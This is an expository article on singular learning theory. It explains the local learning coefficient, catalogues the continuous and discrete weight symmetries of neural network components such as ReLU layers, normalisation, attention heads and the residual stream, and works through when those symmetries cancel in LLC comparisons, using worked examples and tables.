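# How weight symmetries affect comparisons of the local learning coefficient

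## What does the learning coefficient measure, and what is a weight symmetry?

The local learning coefficient (LLC) is a number that describes the shape of a neural network's loss around one setting of its weights. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models, such as neural networks, in which many different parameter settings give the same predictions. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) adapted Watanabe's coefficient, which describes a model as a whole, to the neighbourhood of a single trained network and proposed a way to estimate it by sampling nearby weights. Researchers now track the estimate through training and interpret sudden jumps as signs that a network has acquired new internal structure. According to *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), this work has so far relied on relatively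 small networks and preliminary validation.

A weight symmetry is a change to the weights that leaves the network's function unchanged. Symmetries matter to the local learning coefficient (LLC) because each one turns one good setting of the weights into another, and the LLC measures how plentiful the good settings are.

### Volume near a minimum

A network with d weights corresponds to a point w in d-dimensional space, and its loss L(w) is the average error it makes on the data with those weights. Let w\* be a local minimum of the loss. The minimum set around w\* consists of all nearby weights with exactly the same loss. It may be the single point w\*, or it may be a curve or a higher-dimensional surface. Now allow a small tolerance ε, and let V(ε) be the volume of the weights in a small ball around w\* whose loss is within ε of L(w\*). As ε goes to zero this volume follows a law of the form

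V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the LLC, the integer m is its multiplicity, and c is a constant. A lower λ means the volume shrinks more slowly as the tolerance tightens, so more weights remain close to optimal. A minimum with a lower LLC is called more degenerate.

For the two-dimensional loss L = w₁² + w₂², with both weights between −1 and 1, the weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum fill a disc of radius √ε. Its area is πε, so λ = 1, which is d/2.

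For L = w₁², the loss doesn't depend on w₂, so its minima form a line. The weights with loss below ε fill a strip of area 4√ε along that line, running the length of the square, so λ = 1/2.

For L = w₁²w₂⁴, the condition on the weights is |w₁|w₂² < √ε. When |w₂| is below ε^(1/4), any w₁ satisfies it. For larger |w₂|, w₁ must be within √ε/w₂² of zero. The total area is 8ε^(1/4) − 4√ε. The ε^(1/4) term dominates for small ε, so λ = 1/4. Reducing the tolerance ε by a factor of 10,000 shrinks the disc's area by the same factor, the strip's by a factor of 100, and this region's by a factor of only about 10.

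The logarithm in the volume law appears when two or more coordinates tie for the smallest exponent. For L = w₁²w₂², the same calculation gives a volume of 4√ε(1 + ½ log(1/ε)), so λ = 1/2 with multiplicity 2. By a theorem of Heisuke Hironaka, any analytic loss looks locally like a product of even powers u_j^(2p_j) in suitable coordinates u, and the change of coordinates multiplies volumes by a product of powers u_j^(h_j). Lau and colleagues give the resulting rule that λ is the smallest value of (h_j + 1)/(2p_j) and m is the number of coordinates that attain it. For the disc, the substitution w₁ = u, w₂ = uv turns the loss into u²(1 + v²) and multiplies area by |u|, which gives λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1, as before.

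Steepness has no effect on λ. The loss 100w₁² + w₂² has low-loss regions with a tenth of the disc's area, but they shrink at the same rate. In general, the curvature at a non-degenerate minimum affects only the constant c, and the exponent is always d/2, as Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) point out in *From Global to Local*. Smooth, invertible changes of coordinates also don't change λ or m, because they stretch volumes by a factor that stays between two positive constants.

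The LLC can vary within a single set of minima. For example, the loss L = w₁²w₂⁴ is zero on both axes. Near the point (0, ½), it behaves like w₁²/16 and the LLC is 1/2. Near (½, 0), it behaves like w₂⁴/4 and the LLC is 1/4. Two weight settings can therefore have the same loss, and even compute the same function, but have different LLCs.

### Why λ counts as a number of parameters

The statistical meaning of λ comes from Bayesian learning. Take a prior φ over the weights and n data points, and let L_n be the average loss on those points, with the loss a negative log-likelihood (squared error and cross-entropy both qualify). The posterior probability of a neighbourhood B of w\* is proportional to the integral of exp(−nL_n(w))φ(w) over B. Minus the logarithm of that integral is the local free energy, so a low free energy means a probable neighbourhood. For large n,

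free energy ≈ n L_n(w\*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n.

The term λ log n follows from the volume law. Weights whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n contribute almost nothing to the integral, and the remaining weights have volume V(1/n), which is of order n^(−λ). The formula requires w\* to be at least as degenerate as the other minima in its neighbourhood, and it also requires a technical condition on the variance of the loss.

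The posterior probability of a region of weights depends on both its loss and its degeneracy. Suppose region A has a loss 0.001 lower per data point than region B, but B has an LLC 10 lower than A. The effects of these two differences balance at roughly 117,000 data points. With fewer data points, the posterior favours B, the more degenerate region, although it fits the data worse.

In a regular model, which has a single optimal parameter setting and positive curvature in every direction around it, the complexity term is (d/2) log n, so each parameter adds half a log n, as Levine notes. In a singular model, λ replaces d/2, and 2λ replaces the parameter count. The Bayesian information criterion uses (d/2) log n even for singular models, and Rao, in *Evidence Slopes and Effective Dimension in Singular Linear Models*, proves that this makes it off by (d/2 − λ) log n in certain low-rank linear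 models.

The effective parameter count need not be a whole number. *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models* (Kurumadani, 2024) treats minima at which r parameters affect the predictions to first order and the other d − r only from order q onwards. Under a further independence condition, λ = ½(r + (d − r)/q), so each of the r parameters counts as one effective parameter and each of the others as 1/q. For example, the loss w₁² + w₂⁴ has r = 1 and q = 2, so its LLC is 3/4, or 1.5 effective parameters.

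The LLC measures how precisely a particular model has to set its weights to produce a function, which can differ from how complicated the function itself is. Lau and colleagues give a deliberately awkward example with one weight, f(x, w) = w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), where f₁ is the identity and f₂ is a random lookup table. The LLC is 1/2 when the model has learned the identity and only 1/16 when it has learned the random table, although the table is the more complicated function. The free energy formula also doesn't establish which weights gradient descent will find, because the theorem concerns Bayesian posteriors. Extending it to ordinary training is an open problem.

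### Bounds on the LLC

Exact values require Hironaka's coordinates, which nobody knows how to find for a large network. Two bounds are much easier to obtain.

The lower bound uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at w\*. Its rank r is the number of independent directions in which the loss curves upward to second order, and λ ≥ r/2. The splitting lemma, a standard result, gives coordinates in which the loss above its minimum is a sum of r squares plus a non-negative remainder in the other coordinates. Where the loss is within ε of its minimum, each of the r squared coordinates has size at most √ε, so V(ε) is at most a constant times ε^(r/2). The post *The Hessian rank bounds the learning coefficient* calls this a known result and adds its own upper bound, r/2 + (d − r)/4. A commenter who searched the standard references for a proof of the lower bound found only a sketch,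 but the argument is short enough to check directly. Hessian rank is also used as an effective dimension, for instance in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026). The rank can be less than 2λ because it leaves out the contribution of higher-order terms.

If the minimum set is smooth near w\*, λ is at most half the set's codimension, which is d minus its dimension. This is because the loss rises at most quadratically with distance from the set, so it stays within the tolerance throughout a tube around the set with radius proportional to √ε. The volume of this tube is of order ε^(codimension/2). *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (Kurumadani, 2024) cites the bound from Watanabe's 2009 textbook and notes that most points of a minimum set are smooth in this sense.

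Kurumadani's main example, which has a gap on both sides, is a mixture of two binomial distributions fitted to data from a single binomial. One of its three parameters is the mixing ratio, which has no effect when both components match the data, so the minimum set is a line. The table compares this model with the small losses above, all at the origin.

| Loss | d/2 | Half the Hessian rank | LLC | Half the codimension |
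|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| w₁² | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| w₁² + w₂⁴ | 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 |
| w₁²w₂² | 1 | 0 | 1/2 (multiplicity 2) | 1/2 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Binomial mixture | 3/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 |

When the Hessian rank equals the codimension of the minimum set, the bounds on the LLC are equal and so give its exact value. The only degeneracy is then the flatness along the minimum set, so counting flat directions is enough to find the LLC.

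### Symmetries, discrete and continuous

Most flat directions in a neural network exist because different weights compute the same function. A weight symmetry is a change of weights that preserves this function. The loss depends on the weights only through the function, so a weight symmetry maps minima to minima. Symmetries that one can combine and undo form a group, and the orbit of w\* is the set of weights that the group maps w\* to.

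Some symmetries are discrete. For example, reordering the hidden units of a layer, together with their connections, does not change the output, and a layer of ten distinct units has 10! = 3,628,800 orderings. The orbit is a set of separate points with identical loss landscapes around them. A small ball around one point contains none of the others, so the symmetry does not affect the LLC. Over the whole weight space, the symmetry multiplies V(ε) by 3,628,800, which changes c but not λ. This changes the free energy by a constant of about 15, whatever the size of the dataset.

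An exception occurs where copies merge. The one-weight model f(x) = w²x gives the same function for w and −w. Suppose the inputs have mean square 1. If the target is x, the loss is (w² − 1)², and the minima at w = 1 and w = −1 each have an LLC of 1/2. If the target is zero, the loss is w⁴, and the two minima merge at w = 0, the point the symmetry leaves fixed, where the LLC is 1/4.

Continuous symmetries differ in that they connect w\* to other minima through an unbroken path. Consider a single linear unit with three weights, f(x) = a(u₁x₁ + u₂x₂), and inputs that are uncorrelated with unit variance. Multiplying a by any positive number t and dividing u₁ and u₂ by t leaves f unchanged. The orbit is a curve, so its dimension k is 1. In general, a k-dimensional orbit lies inside the minimum set, whose codimension is then at most d − k, so the upper bound on the LLC falls by k/2 to λ ≤ (d −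 k)/2. For this unit, the bound falls from 3/2 to 1. If the unit has learned a non-zero function, the LLC is exactly 1, since the Hessian has rank 2.

The same unit has another flat direction when the target is zero and the unit matches it by setting a = 0, with u₁ and u₂ not both zero. The function then stays zero for any values of u₁ and u₂, so the minimum set around such a point is a plane. The loss curves upward only in the direction of a, and the LLC is 1/2. Rescaling accounts for one of the two flat directions, and the other exists only because a = 0.

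Rescaling is an always-present symmetry because it results from the architecture and holds at every setting of the weights. Other terms in the literature for this kind of symmetry are "generic" and "global". The additional freedom at a = 0 is a parameter-dependent symmetry, usually called "non-generic", "local" or "hidden".

Since 2023, some writing on singular learning theory has claimed that the always-present symmetries are not very interesting, because the architecture determines them in advance and they hold for any weights. On this view, the interesting symmetries are the parameter-dependent ones, which a network can form or break during training. The view also holds that forming or breaking them changes the network's effective number of parameters, which causes the abrupt transitions that researchers look for in the LLC.

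## Which symmetries hold at every parameter value?

The architecture should determine which symmetries hold at every parameter value, so it should be possible to list them component by component. Most of them follow from one rule, which the survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2026) gives in general form. The rule applies to a layer that computes W₂σ(W₁x + b), where W₁ and b hold the incoming weights and biases of H hidden units, W₂ holds their outgoing weights, and the activation function σ acts on each unit separately. If an invertible H × H matrix G satisfies σ(Gz) = ρ(G)σ(z) for every z, where ρ(G) is also an invertible matrix, then multiplying W₁ and b by G on the left and W₂ by ρ(G)⁻¹ on the right leaves the layer's function unchanged. Finding these symmetries therefore means finding the matrices G that satisfy this condition for the layer's activation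 function.

### Linear layers and hidden units

Two consecutive linear layers have no activation function between them, so any invertible H × H matrix G gives a symmetry, because (W₂G⁻¹)(GW₁) = W₂W₁. These matrices form a group of dimension H². G leaves both weight matrices unchanged if (G − I)W₁ = 0 and W₂(G − I) = 0. If W₁ has rank r₁ and W₂ has rank r₂, the solutions form a family of dimension (H − r₁)(H − r₂), so the orbit has dimension H² − (H − r₁)(H − r₂). This equals H² when at least one matrix has rank H. With ten linear units between three inputs and two outputs, neither matrix can have rank 10, and when both have full rank the orbit has dimension 100 − 7 × 8 = 44. The symmetry holds at every parameter value, but the dimension of its orbit can drop at special ones.

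Far fewer matrices G preserve the network's function when the layer has an activation function. If every unit in the layer uses the same activation function, G can always be a permutation matrix, which reorders the units. These permutations form a set of dimension 0.

Because tanh is odd, meaning that tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), negating a tanh unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights together also leaves the output unchanged. A layer of H tanh units has 2^H such sign choices, which again form a set of dimension 0. Counting permutations as well, a layer of ten tanh units has 10! × 2¹⁰, or about 3.7 billion, equivalent copies of each generic weight setting.

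ReLU, the function max(0, z), satisfies ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for any positive c. A ReLU unit can therefore be rescaled like the single linear unit, provided the bias scales along with the incoming weights. Each unit has its own continuously varying c, so a layer of H units has a rescaling symmetry of dimension H. A deep ReLU network has one such dimension for each hidden unit, except for units whose weights and bias are all zero, which rescaling leaves unchanged.

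GELU, the activation function in GPT-2, looks similar to ReLU but has no rescaling symmetry. It is GELU(z) = zΦ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Multiplying the input by a positive number c gives czΦ(cz). For this to be a fixed multiple of zΦ(z), the ratio Φ(cz)/Φ(z) would have to be the same for every z. The ratio approaches 1 for large positive z, so it would have to equal 1 everywhere, which happens only at c = 1. For example, GELU(2) is 1.95, while twice GELU(1) is 1.68. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, show that every non-affine function with ReLU's scaling property has the form δ|z| + mz with δ ≠ 0. Such functions have a corner at zero, where GELU is smooth. GELU isn't odd either, so it has no sign-flip symmetry, and the only symmetries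 of a GELU layer that hold at every parameter value are reorderings of its units.

### Normalisation

Normalisation layers produce a different kind of scaling symmetry, which needs no compensating change elsewhere. Batch normalisation subtracts each unit's mean over a batch of inputs and divides by its standard deviation. If a linear map W feeds the normalisation, multiplying one row of W by a positive number scales that unit's deviations from the mean and its standard deviation by the same factor, which cancels. This symmetry has one dimension per unit.

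Layer normalisation computes the mean and standard deviation across the units, separately for each input. Scaling a single row of W would change the other units' outputs, so only a common factor for the whole matrix cancels, and the scaling symmetry has dimension 1. Subtracting the mean also cancels any vector added to every row of W, which adds one more dimension for each column of W.

### Attention heads

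An attention head moves information between token positions. Let x_i be the row vector at position i. The head computes a query x_iW_Q and a key x_jW_K, each of length p, and their dot product scores how much position i should attend to position j. A softmax turns the scores for each i into attention weights a_ij that sum to one. The head then adds Σ_j a_ij x_jW_VW_O to position i, where W_V produces a value vector of length p and W_O maps it back to the model's width.

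The query and key matrices affect the output only through the score x_iW_QW_Kᵀx_jᵀ. For any invertible p × p matrix A, replacing W_Q with W_QA⁻¹ and W_K with W_KAᵀ gives the product W_QA⁻¹AW_Kᵀ = W_QW_Kᵀ, so the scores and the attention weights stay the same.

Replacing the value matrix W_V with W_VB⁻¹ and the output matrix W_O with BW_O leaves the attention head's output unchanged. B⁻¹ and B cancel despite the softmax because each attention weight is a single number multiplying a whole vector. A and B can be chosen independently, and each contributes p² dimensions. As with linear layers, the orbit has the full 2p² dimensions if at least one matrix in each pair has rank p.

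GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and p = 64, so the two freedoms add up to 144 × 2 × 64² = 1,179,648 dimensions. This is just under 1% of the model's 124,439,808 weights. Within a single head, whose four matrices hold 4 × 768 × 64 = 196,608 weights, the share is 1/24.

The full count for GPT-2 small is higher, because some of its biases and normalisation weights are redundant too. Changing a head's key bias adds the same amount to every score for a given query, and a shared shift doesn't change softmax's output, so the model's 144 × 64 = 9,216 key biases have no effect on its function. Changing a value bias adds a constant to the head's output, because the attention weights sum to one, and the output bias can cancel it. That adds another 9,216. Each of the 24 layer normalisations inside the blocks also has 768 learned gains and 768 learned biases, which the matrices and biases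 that follow can absorb, adding 36,864 more. Together these come to less than 5% of the contribution from the head matrices.

The number of symmetry dimensions in a head depends on its design. Many newer models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate pairs of coordinates in the queries and keys by an angle that grows with the token's position. A must then commute with those rotations. If each pair rotates at a different speed, A has only two free numbers per pair, so in a head of width 64 the symmetry between query and key falls from 4,096 dimensions to 64. The symmetry between value and output is unchanged.

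### The residual stream

Transformer layers communicate through the residual stream, a vector at each token position to which every attention and feed-forward layer adds its output. Researchers often describe the stream as having no preferred basis, which is correct for a transformer without normalisation. In such a transformer, multiplying everything that writes to the stream by an invertible matrix M, and everything that reads from it by M⁻¹, leaves the network's function unchanged. The stream is a sum of written vectors, so it becomes M times its old value, and the M⁻¹ in each reader cancels the M. For GPT-2's width of 768, this group of symmetries would have dimension 768² = 589,824.

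GPT-2, however, applies layer normalisation before every read. The reading matrix can undo a fixed linear change, but layer normalisation also divides by the standard deviation, which depends on the input. For example, ignoring the mean, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) normalise to (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). If M doubles the first coordinate, they normalise to about (0.83, 0.55) and (0.94, 0.35). Recovering the old first coordinate requires multiplying the new one by 0.72 for the first vector and by 0.85 for the second, and no fixed matrix makes the right correction for every input.

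In general, M must multiply the standard deviation of every vector by the same factor. On vectors whose coordinates average zero, M must therefore act as a rotation or reflection times a single overall scale, apart from any shift it adds equally to all coordinates. These vectors form a 767-dimensional space, whose rotations have dimension 767 × 766/2 = 293,761, and the scale adds 1. The normalisation removes the mean before any layer reads the stream, so M can alter the mean freely, which adds 768, for a total of 294,530. Layer normalisation therefore rules out the stretches and skews, about half of the original dimensions, and keeps the rotations. In practice the overall scale is only an approximate symmetry, because implementations add a small constant to the variance before dividing.

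GPT-2 small loses the rotations as well. It uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to compute predictions from the stream, so any change to the matrix affects both. The final normalisation multiplies each coordinate by its own gain before the predictions are computed. A rotation preserves the predictions only if it turns the diagonal matrix of gains into another diagonal matrix. If the gains are all different, no continuous family of rotations does this, barring coincidences. A transformer with separate embedding and output matrices keeps the 294,530 dimensions.

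| Component | Change to the weights | Dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Any hidden layer of identical units | Reorder the units | 0 |
| H tanh units | Flip signs of incoming and outgoing weights | 0 |
| H ReLU units | Incoming weights times c, outgoing divided by c | H |
| Two linear layers joined by width H | Insert G and G⁻¹ | H² |
| Linear map before batch normalisation, H units | Scale each unit's incoming weights | H |
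| Linear map before layer normalisation | Scale all incoming weights together | 1 |
| Attention head of width p | Insert A between query and key, B between value and output | 2p² |
| Residual stream of width n, no normalisation | Any change of basis | n² |
| Residual stream of width n, layer normalisation, untied embeddings | Rotations, scale, changes to the mean | n(n − 1)/2 + 2 |

The dimensions are those of the full symmetry, which the orbit attains under the rank conditions above.

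### Is the list complete?

A list of symmetries is complete, in the survey's sense, if it connects any two weight settings that compute the same function. No list like the one above can be complete at every parameter value. For example, the linear unit with a = 0 has freedom that rescaling doesn't account for. The theorems therefore have conditions that exclude such values. To show that the list includes every symmetry that holds at all parameter values, it is enough to find one open region of weight space where the listed symmetries are the only ones, because a symmetry that holds everywhere also holds there.

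For tanh networks with one hidden layer, Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that reorderings and sign flips are the only symmetries if the network is irreducible. A network is irreducible if every unit has a non-zero incoming weight and a non-zero outgoing weight, and no two units have the same incoming weights and bias up to sign. Chen, Lu and Hecht-Nielsen (1993), in *On the Geometry of Feedforward Neural Network Error Surfaces*, studied the group that reorderings and flips generate. They showed that the copies of an optimal weight vector all lie on one sphere, as expected, since these operations preserve the sum of squared weights. According to the reading notes *Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023), their theory does not entirely rule out continuous symmetries. Kurková and Kainen (1994), in *Functionally Equivalent Feedforward Neural Networks*, characterised the equivalent weight settings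 for a much wider class of activation functions, still with a single hidden layer. The survey describes this class as functions that level off to constants.

*Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output* (Fefferman and Markel, 1993) extends the tanh result to any number of layers. It assumes that the weights are non-zero, that the biases in a layer are non-zero and differ in absolute value, and that the ratio of two weights leaving the same unit is never a fraction with a small denominator. Generic networks meet these conditions, but Fefferman and Markel wanted to replace them with minimal ones.

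ReLU networks are harder because a unit outputs zero on half of its input space, where its weights can change without affecting the network's output. A ReLU network is linear on each of many regions of input space, and some unit switches on or off at each border between regions. Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, used these borders to recover the weights. The border of a first-layer unit is a flat hyperplane, whose equation gives the unit's weights up to scale and sign. The border of a later unit bends where it crosses that of an earlier one, and the size of the bend gives the weight between them. They proved that this method recovers the hidden layers up to reordering and rescaling, outside a set of measure zero, if neighbouring regions have different linear functions and the borders of any two connected units intersect.

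Mary Phuong (Bui Thi Mai) and Christoph Lampert proved in 2020 that a nonempty open set of parameters has only these two symmetries. Rolnick and Körding describe the result as covering every architecture, but *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) states it for networks whose layers never get wider from input to output, and adds the case in which no hidden layer is narrower than the input. Neither theorem covers a network with three inputs and hidden layers of five and then two units.

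Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, closed most of the remaining gap. They prove that whenever the input and every hidden layer have width at least two, there is an open set of parameters whose only symmetries are reordering and rescaling. They compare these parameters with all others, whereas Phuong and Lampert's theorem compared them only with generic ones. A network's functional dimension is the number of independent ways in which small weight changes can alter its function. The result implies that the largest functional dimension of such a network is the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units. A network with two inputs, hidden layers of five and three units, and three outputs has 45 weights and biases and 8 hidden units, so its largest functional dimension is 37. Rescaling is therefore the only continuous symmetry that holds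 at every parameter value in a ReLU network of this kind. The theorem covers an open set, however, and a ReLU network can have further symmetries elsewhere in weight space.

These theorems assume that two networks agree on all inputs, but a loss depends only on the inputs in the data. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) contains a version that requires the two networks to agree only on a given domain, but it places more technical conditions on both.

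There is less evidence for transformers. Zhao and colleagues report that Henry and colleagues proved that deep networks of simplified attention layers without softmax have only three kinds of symmetry: a matrix freedom between query and key, a matrix freedom between the values of one layer and the queries and keys of the next, and a rescaling of the scores that is offset by rescaling the values. Henry and colleagues conjecture, with numerical support, that restoring softmax breaks only the last of these. This work covers only attention layers, without the feed-forward layers and normalisation of GPT-2. The 1,179,648 dimensions are therefore a proven minimum for GPT-2's always-present symmetry, but nobody has proved a matching upper limit.

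## When does the effect of always-present symmetries cancel in a comparison?

An LLC is hard to interpret on its own, so researchers mostly compare LLCs, for example at two checkpoints of one training run or in two networks trained with different batch sizes. Lau and colleagues find the estimates useful for models that share a context, and they change one factor at a time. An always-present symmetry cancels in such a comparison if it has the same effect on both LLCs. Whether it does depends on k, the dimension of the orbit.

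### The offset

Suppose a ReLU unit has one incoming weight u and one outgoing weight a, both positive, and its target is ReLU(x). Up to a constant factor, the loss is (au − 1)². In the coordinates p = au and s = ½ log(u/a), the loss is (p − 1)², which doesn't depend on s. Rescaling the unit by c leaves p unchanged and adds log c to s. This change of coordinates preserves area, so the weights with loss below ε fill a strip of width 2√ε in p that runs along the whole range of s. The LLC is 1/2, the same as for a model whose only parameter is p.

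The construction extends to any continuous always-present symmetry if the orbits of w\* and all nearby points have the same dimension k. These orbits divide a small neighbourhood of w\* into k-dimensional sheets. One can choose k coordinates z that run along the sheets and d − k coordinates y that label them. Moving along a sheet leaves the function unchanged, so the loss depends only on y. The volume V(ε) is therefore the volume of low-loss values of y multiplied by the extent of z, up to a factor that stays between two positive constants. The LLC and the multiplicity at w\* thus equal those of a loss with only d − k variables. This LLC is at most (d − k)/2, and it equals (d − k)/2 when the loss curves upward in every direction of y.

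The gap between d/2 and the LLC then has two parts:

d/2 − λ = k/2 + ρ, where ρ = (d − k)/2 − λ.

The first part, k/2, is the offset, and it is the same at every point whose orbit has dimension k. The remainder ρ depends on the point. If two points w₁ and w₂ of the same network both have orbits of dimension k, the offsets cancel and λ₁ − λ₂ = ρ₂ − ρ₁, so a researcher can compare the two checkpoints without knowing k.

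Parameter-dependent symmetries contribute to the remainder ρ, and so does any direction in which the loss rises more slowly than quadratically. The remainder is therefore not a count of extra symmetries. For example, the loss w₁² + w₂⁴ has an LLC of 3/4 and a remainder of 1/4, even though it has a single minimum, which no continuous symmetry moves.

### Position along the orbit

Comparisons also require the LLC to be constant along each orbit, because two training runs can find the same function at different scalings of its units. Lau and colleagues prove that smooth, invertible changes of coordinates preserve the LLC, which also justifies the change of coordinates above. Rescaling is such a change, and it leaves the loss unchanged, so the LLC is the same at w\* and at every rescaled copy of w\*.

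Many older measures of flatness lack this property. In the two-weight example, the largest curvature of the loss is 4 at u = a = 1 and about 200 at u = 0.1 and a = 10, although the unit computes the same function at both points. The LLC is 1/2 at both. Dinh and colleagues used rescalings of this kind in 2017 to criticise curvature-based measures of flatness.

The volume V(ε) at a fixed tolerance isn't invariant either. If a unit has 10 incoming and 5 outgoing weights, doubling the incoming weights and halving the outgoing ones multiplies volumes by 2¹⁰/2⁵ = 32. This factor is the same at every tolerance, so it changes c but not λ. Lau and colleagues point out that the LLC's invariance depends on it being a limit as ε goes to zero. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) describes the rescaling directions as superfluous degrees of freedom that ideally should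 not affect a measuring tool.

### A network with 300 weights

For example, a network with 10 inputs, 20 ReLU units, 5 outputs and no biases has d = 20 × (10 + 5) = 300 weights. Unit j has incoming weights u_j and outgoing weights v_j, and it contributes v_j ReLU(u_j·x) to the output. If r_j is the length of u_j, this contribution depends only on the direction of u_j, which takes 9 numbers to specify, and on the vector r_j v_j, which takes 5. Changing r_j while holding those 14 numbers fixed does not change the function. There is one such number per unit, so k = 20, the offset is k/2 = 10, and the ceiling on the LLC is 140 rather than 150.

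The LLC can reach this upper bound. Suppose the network fits its target exactly under squared error, the inputs spread over the whole input space, every unit has non-zero incoming and outgoing weights, and no two incoming vectors are parallel. Each unit then leaves a crease in the function along the hyperplane where it switches on. Turning u_j moves this crease, and changing r_j v_j changes its sharpness. No other unit has a crease in the same place, so none can compensate. Changing the 280 remaining numbers in any combination therefore alters the function to first order, so the loss curves upward in 280 directions and the LLC is exactly 140.

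Now suppose the target needs only 19 units, and the network fits it with the outgoing weights of the last unit at zero. The last unit then contributes nothing, whatever its incoming weights are. Its 5 outgoing weights still affect the loss, so the loss curves upward in 19 × 14 + 5 = 271 directions and the LLC is 135.5. This is 14.5 below d/2, and the offset accounts for 10 of that. The other 4.5 comes from the idle unit's incoming vector, which can change freely in 10 directions. Rescaling already accounts for one of them, the vector's length, and the other nine lower the LLC by 1/2 each. The offset lowers both LLCs by 10, so it cancels when they are subtracted, leaving 140 − 135.5 = 4.5.

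### Permutations shift the LLC by zero

Permuting hidden units doesn't lower a network's effective dimension, because discrete symmetries contribute nothing to k. Lists of always-present symmetries usually include these permutations alongside the rescaling of ReLU units. The post *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* does this while discussing how symmetries lower effective dimension, so a reader could easily conclude, mistakenly, that permutations lower it too.

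Permutations multiply the number of equivalent weight settings. According to *Topological obstruction to the training of shallow ReLU neural networks* (2024), any sequence of rescalings and permutations in a network with one hidden layer reduces to one rescaling followed by one permutation. The weights equivalent to a generic setting of the 300-weight network therefore form 20! separate 20-dimensional surfaces. If the prior treats all units alike, each surface has the same posterior probability, so counting all of them instead of one lowers the free energy by log 20!, or about 42.3.

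With a million data points, the complexity term λ log n is about 1,934 for λ = 140, and 42.3 is as large as the effect of changing λ by 3.1. With a billion data points, the equivalent change in λ is only 2.0. This equivalent change tends to zero as n grows, whereas an actual change in the LLC would stay the same size.

The constant also cancels when both networks have the same number of distinct units. At width 40 it is log 40!, about 110.3, which is large enough to matter when someone uses the free energy to choose between widths with a moderate amount of data. A local free energy covers only one of the copies, so it never includes this constant.

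### Conditions for cancellation

The offset cancels when k has the same value on both sides of the comparison. In practice this requires the following:

- Both networks have the same architecture, including widths and activation functions.
- The comparison is between LLCs themselves, without the parameter count d.
- The same kind of weights can vary on both sides, and any frozen weights are frozen on both.
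- The loss has the same symmetries on both sides, which rules out adding weight decay to only one of them.
- Both points have orbits of the full dimension.

The table shows how the ceiling for the network with 10 inputs and 5 outputs changes when one of these choices changes.

| Network and loss | Weights that vary | k | Ceiling on the LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ReLU units | 300 | 20 | 140 |
| 40 ReLU units | 600 | 40 | 280 |
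| 20 tanh units | 300 | 0 | 150 |
| 20 ReLU units, weight decay in the loss | 300 | 0 | 150 |
| 20 ReLU units, outgoing weights frozen | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| 20 ReLU units, incoming weights frozen | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| 20 ReLU units, all but one unit frozen | 15 | 1 | 7 |

### Different widths, activations and ratios

Increasing the width from 20 to 40 raises the offset from 10 to 20. Suppose both networks fit the 20-unit target exactly, and the wider one has 20 idle units with zero outgoing weights. Each idle unit adds 5/2 to the LLC, so the wider network has an LLC of 190 and the narrower one 140, although they compute the same function. The LLC rises by 50 because d/2 rises by 150, while the offset and the remainder, which are subtracted from it, rise by 10 and 90. Correcting for the offset alone would not make the two LLCs comparable, because each is relative to its own model.

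Changing the activation function is a cleaner case because d stays fixed. Tanh units have no continuous rescaling, as *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes, so a tanh network of the same shape with no redundant units can reach an LLC of 150, while the ReLU network can reach at most 140. Rescaling accounts for the whole difference of 10, so the difference is not evidence that the ReLU network learned a simpler solution. The correction is easy to calculate by hand for a network this small, but nobody has proved the exact total offset for GPT-2 small, where the attention heads alone contribute at least 589,824.

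The ratio λ₁/λ₂ of two LLCs is also unaffected by the redundant directions, because each LLC equals that of a loss on the d − k coordinates that matter. Ratios that include d are affected, even within one architecture. For example, 2λ/d is an unreliable measure of the fraction of parameters that a network uses, because it can't exceed 280/300, or 93%, for the 300-weight network, even when that network has no redundancy beyond rescaling. This ceiling depends on the shape of the layer. With 100 inputs and 50 outputs it would be 149/150, or 99.3%, because each unit would have 150 weights and still only one rescaling. An attention head in GPT-2 small has a ceiling of 23/24, or 95.8%. Comparing 2λ/d across these architectures would show differences that training didn't cause.

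The ratio of two gaps from d/2 has the same problem. The two 300-weight networks above have gaps of 10 and 14.5, so the second appears 45% more degenerate. Their remainders are 0 and 4.5, so only the second point has degeneracy specific to it.

### Freezing some of the weights

Researchers often want an LLC for one part of a network. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, define one by splitting the weights into a component V and the rest, U. They hold U at its trained value u\* and let only the weights v in V vary. They may also replace the training distribution q with another distribution q′. Let vol(t) be the volume of those v near v\* for which the loss on q′ is within t of its value at the trained weights. The refined LLC is

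λ(w\*; V, q′) = −lim log₂[vol(t/2)/vol(t)] as t → 0.

If vol(t) is proportional to t^λ, halving t divides the volume by 2^λ, and the formula returns λ. This is the number of extra bits needed to specify the component's weights when the tolerance halves. The definition gives the ordinary LLC when all the weights are free and the data is unchanged. Freezing some weights while keeping the original data gives the weight-refined LLC, and changing only the data gives the data-refined LLC.

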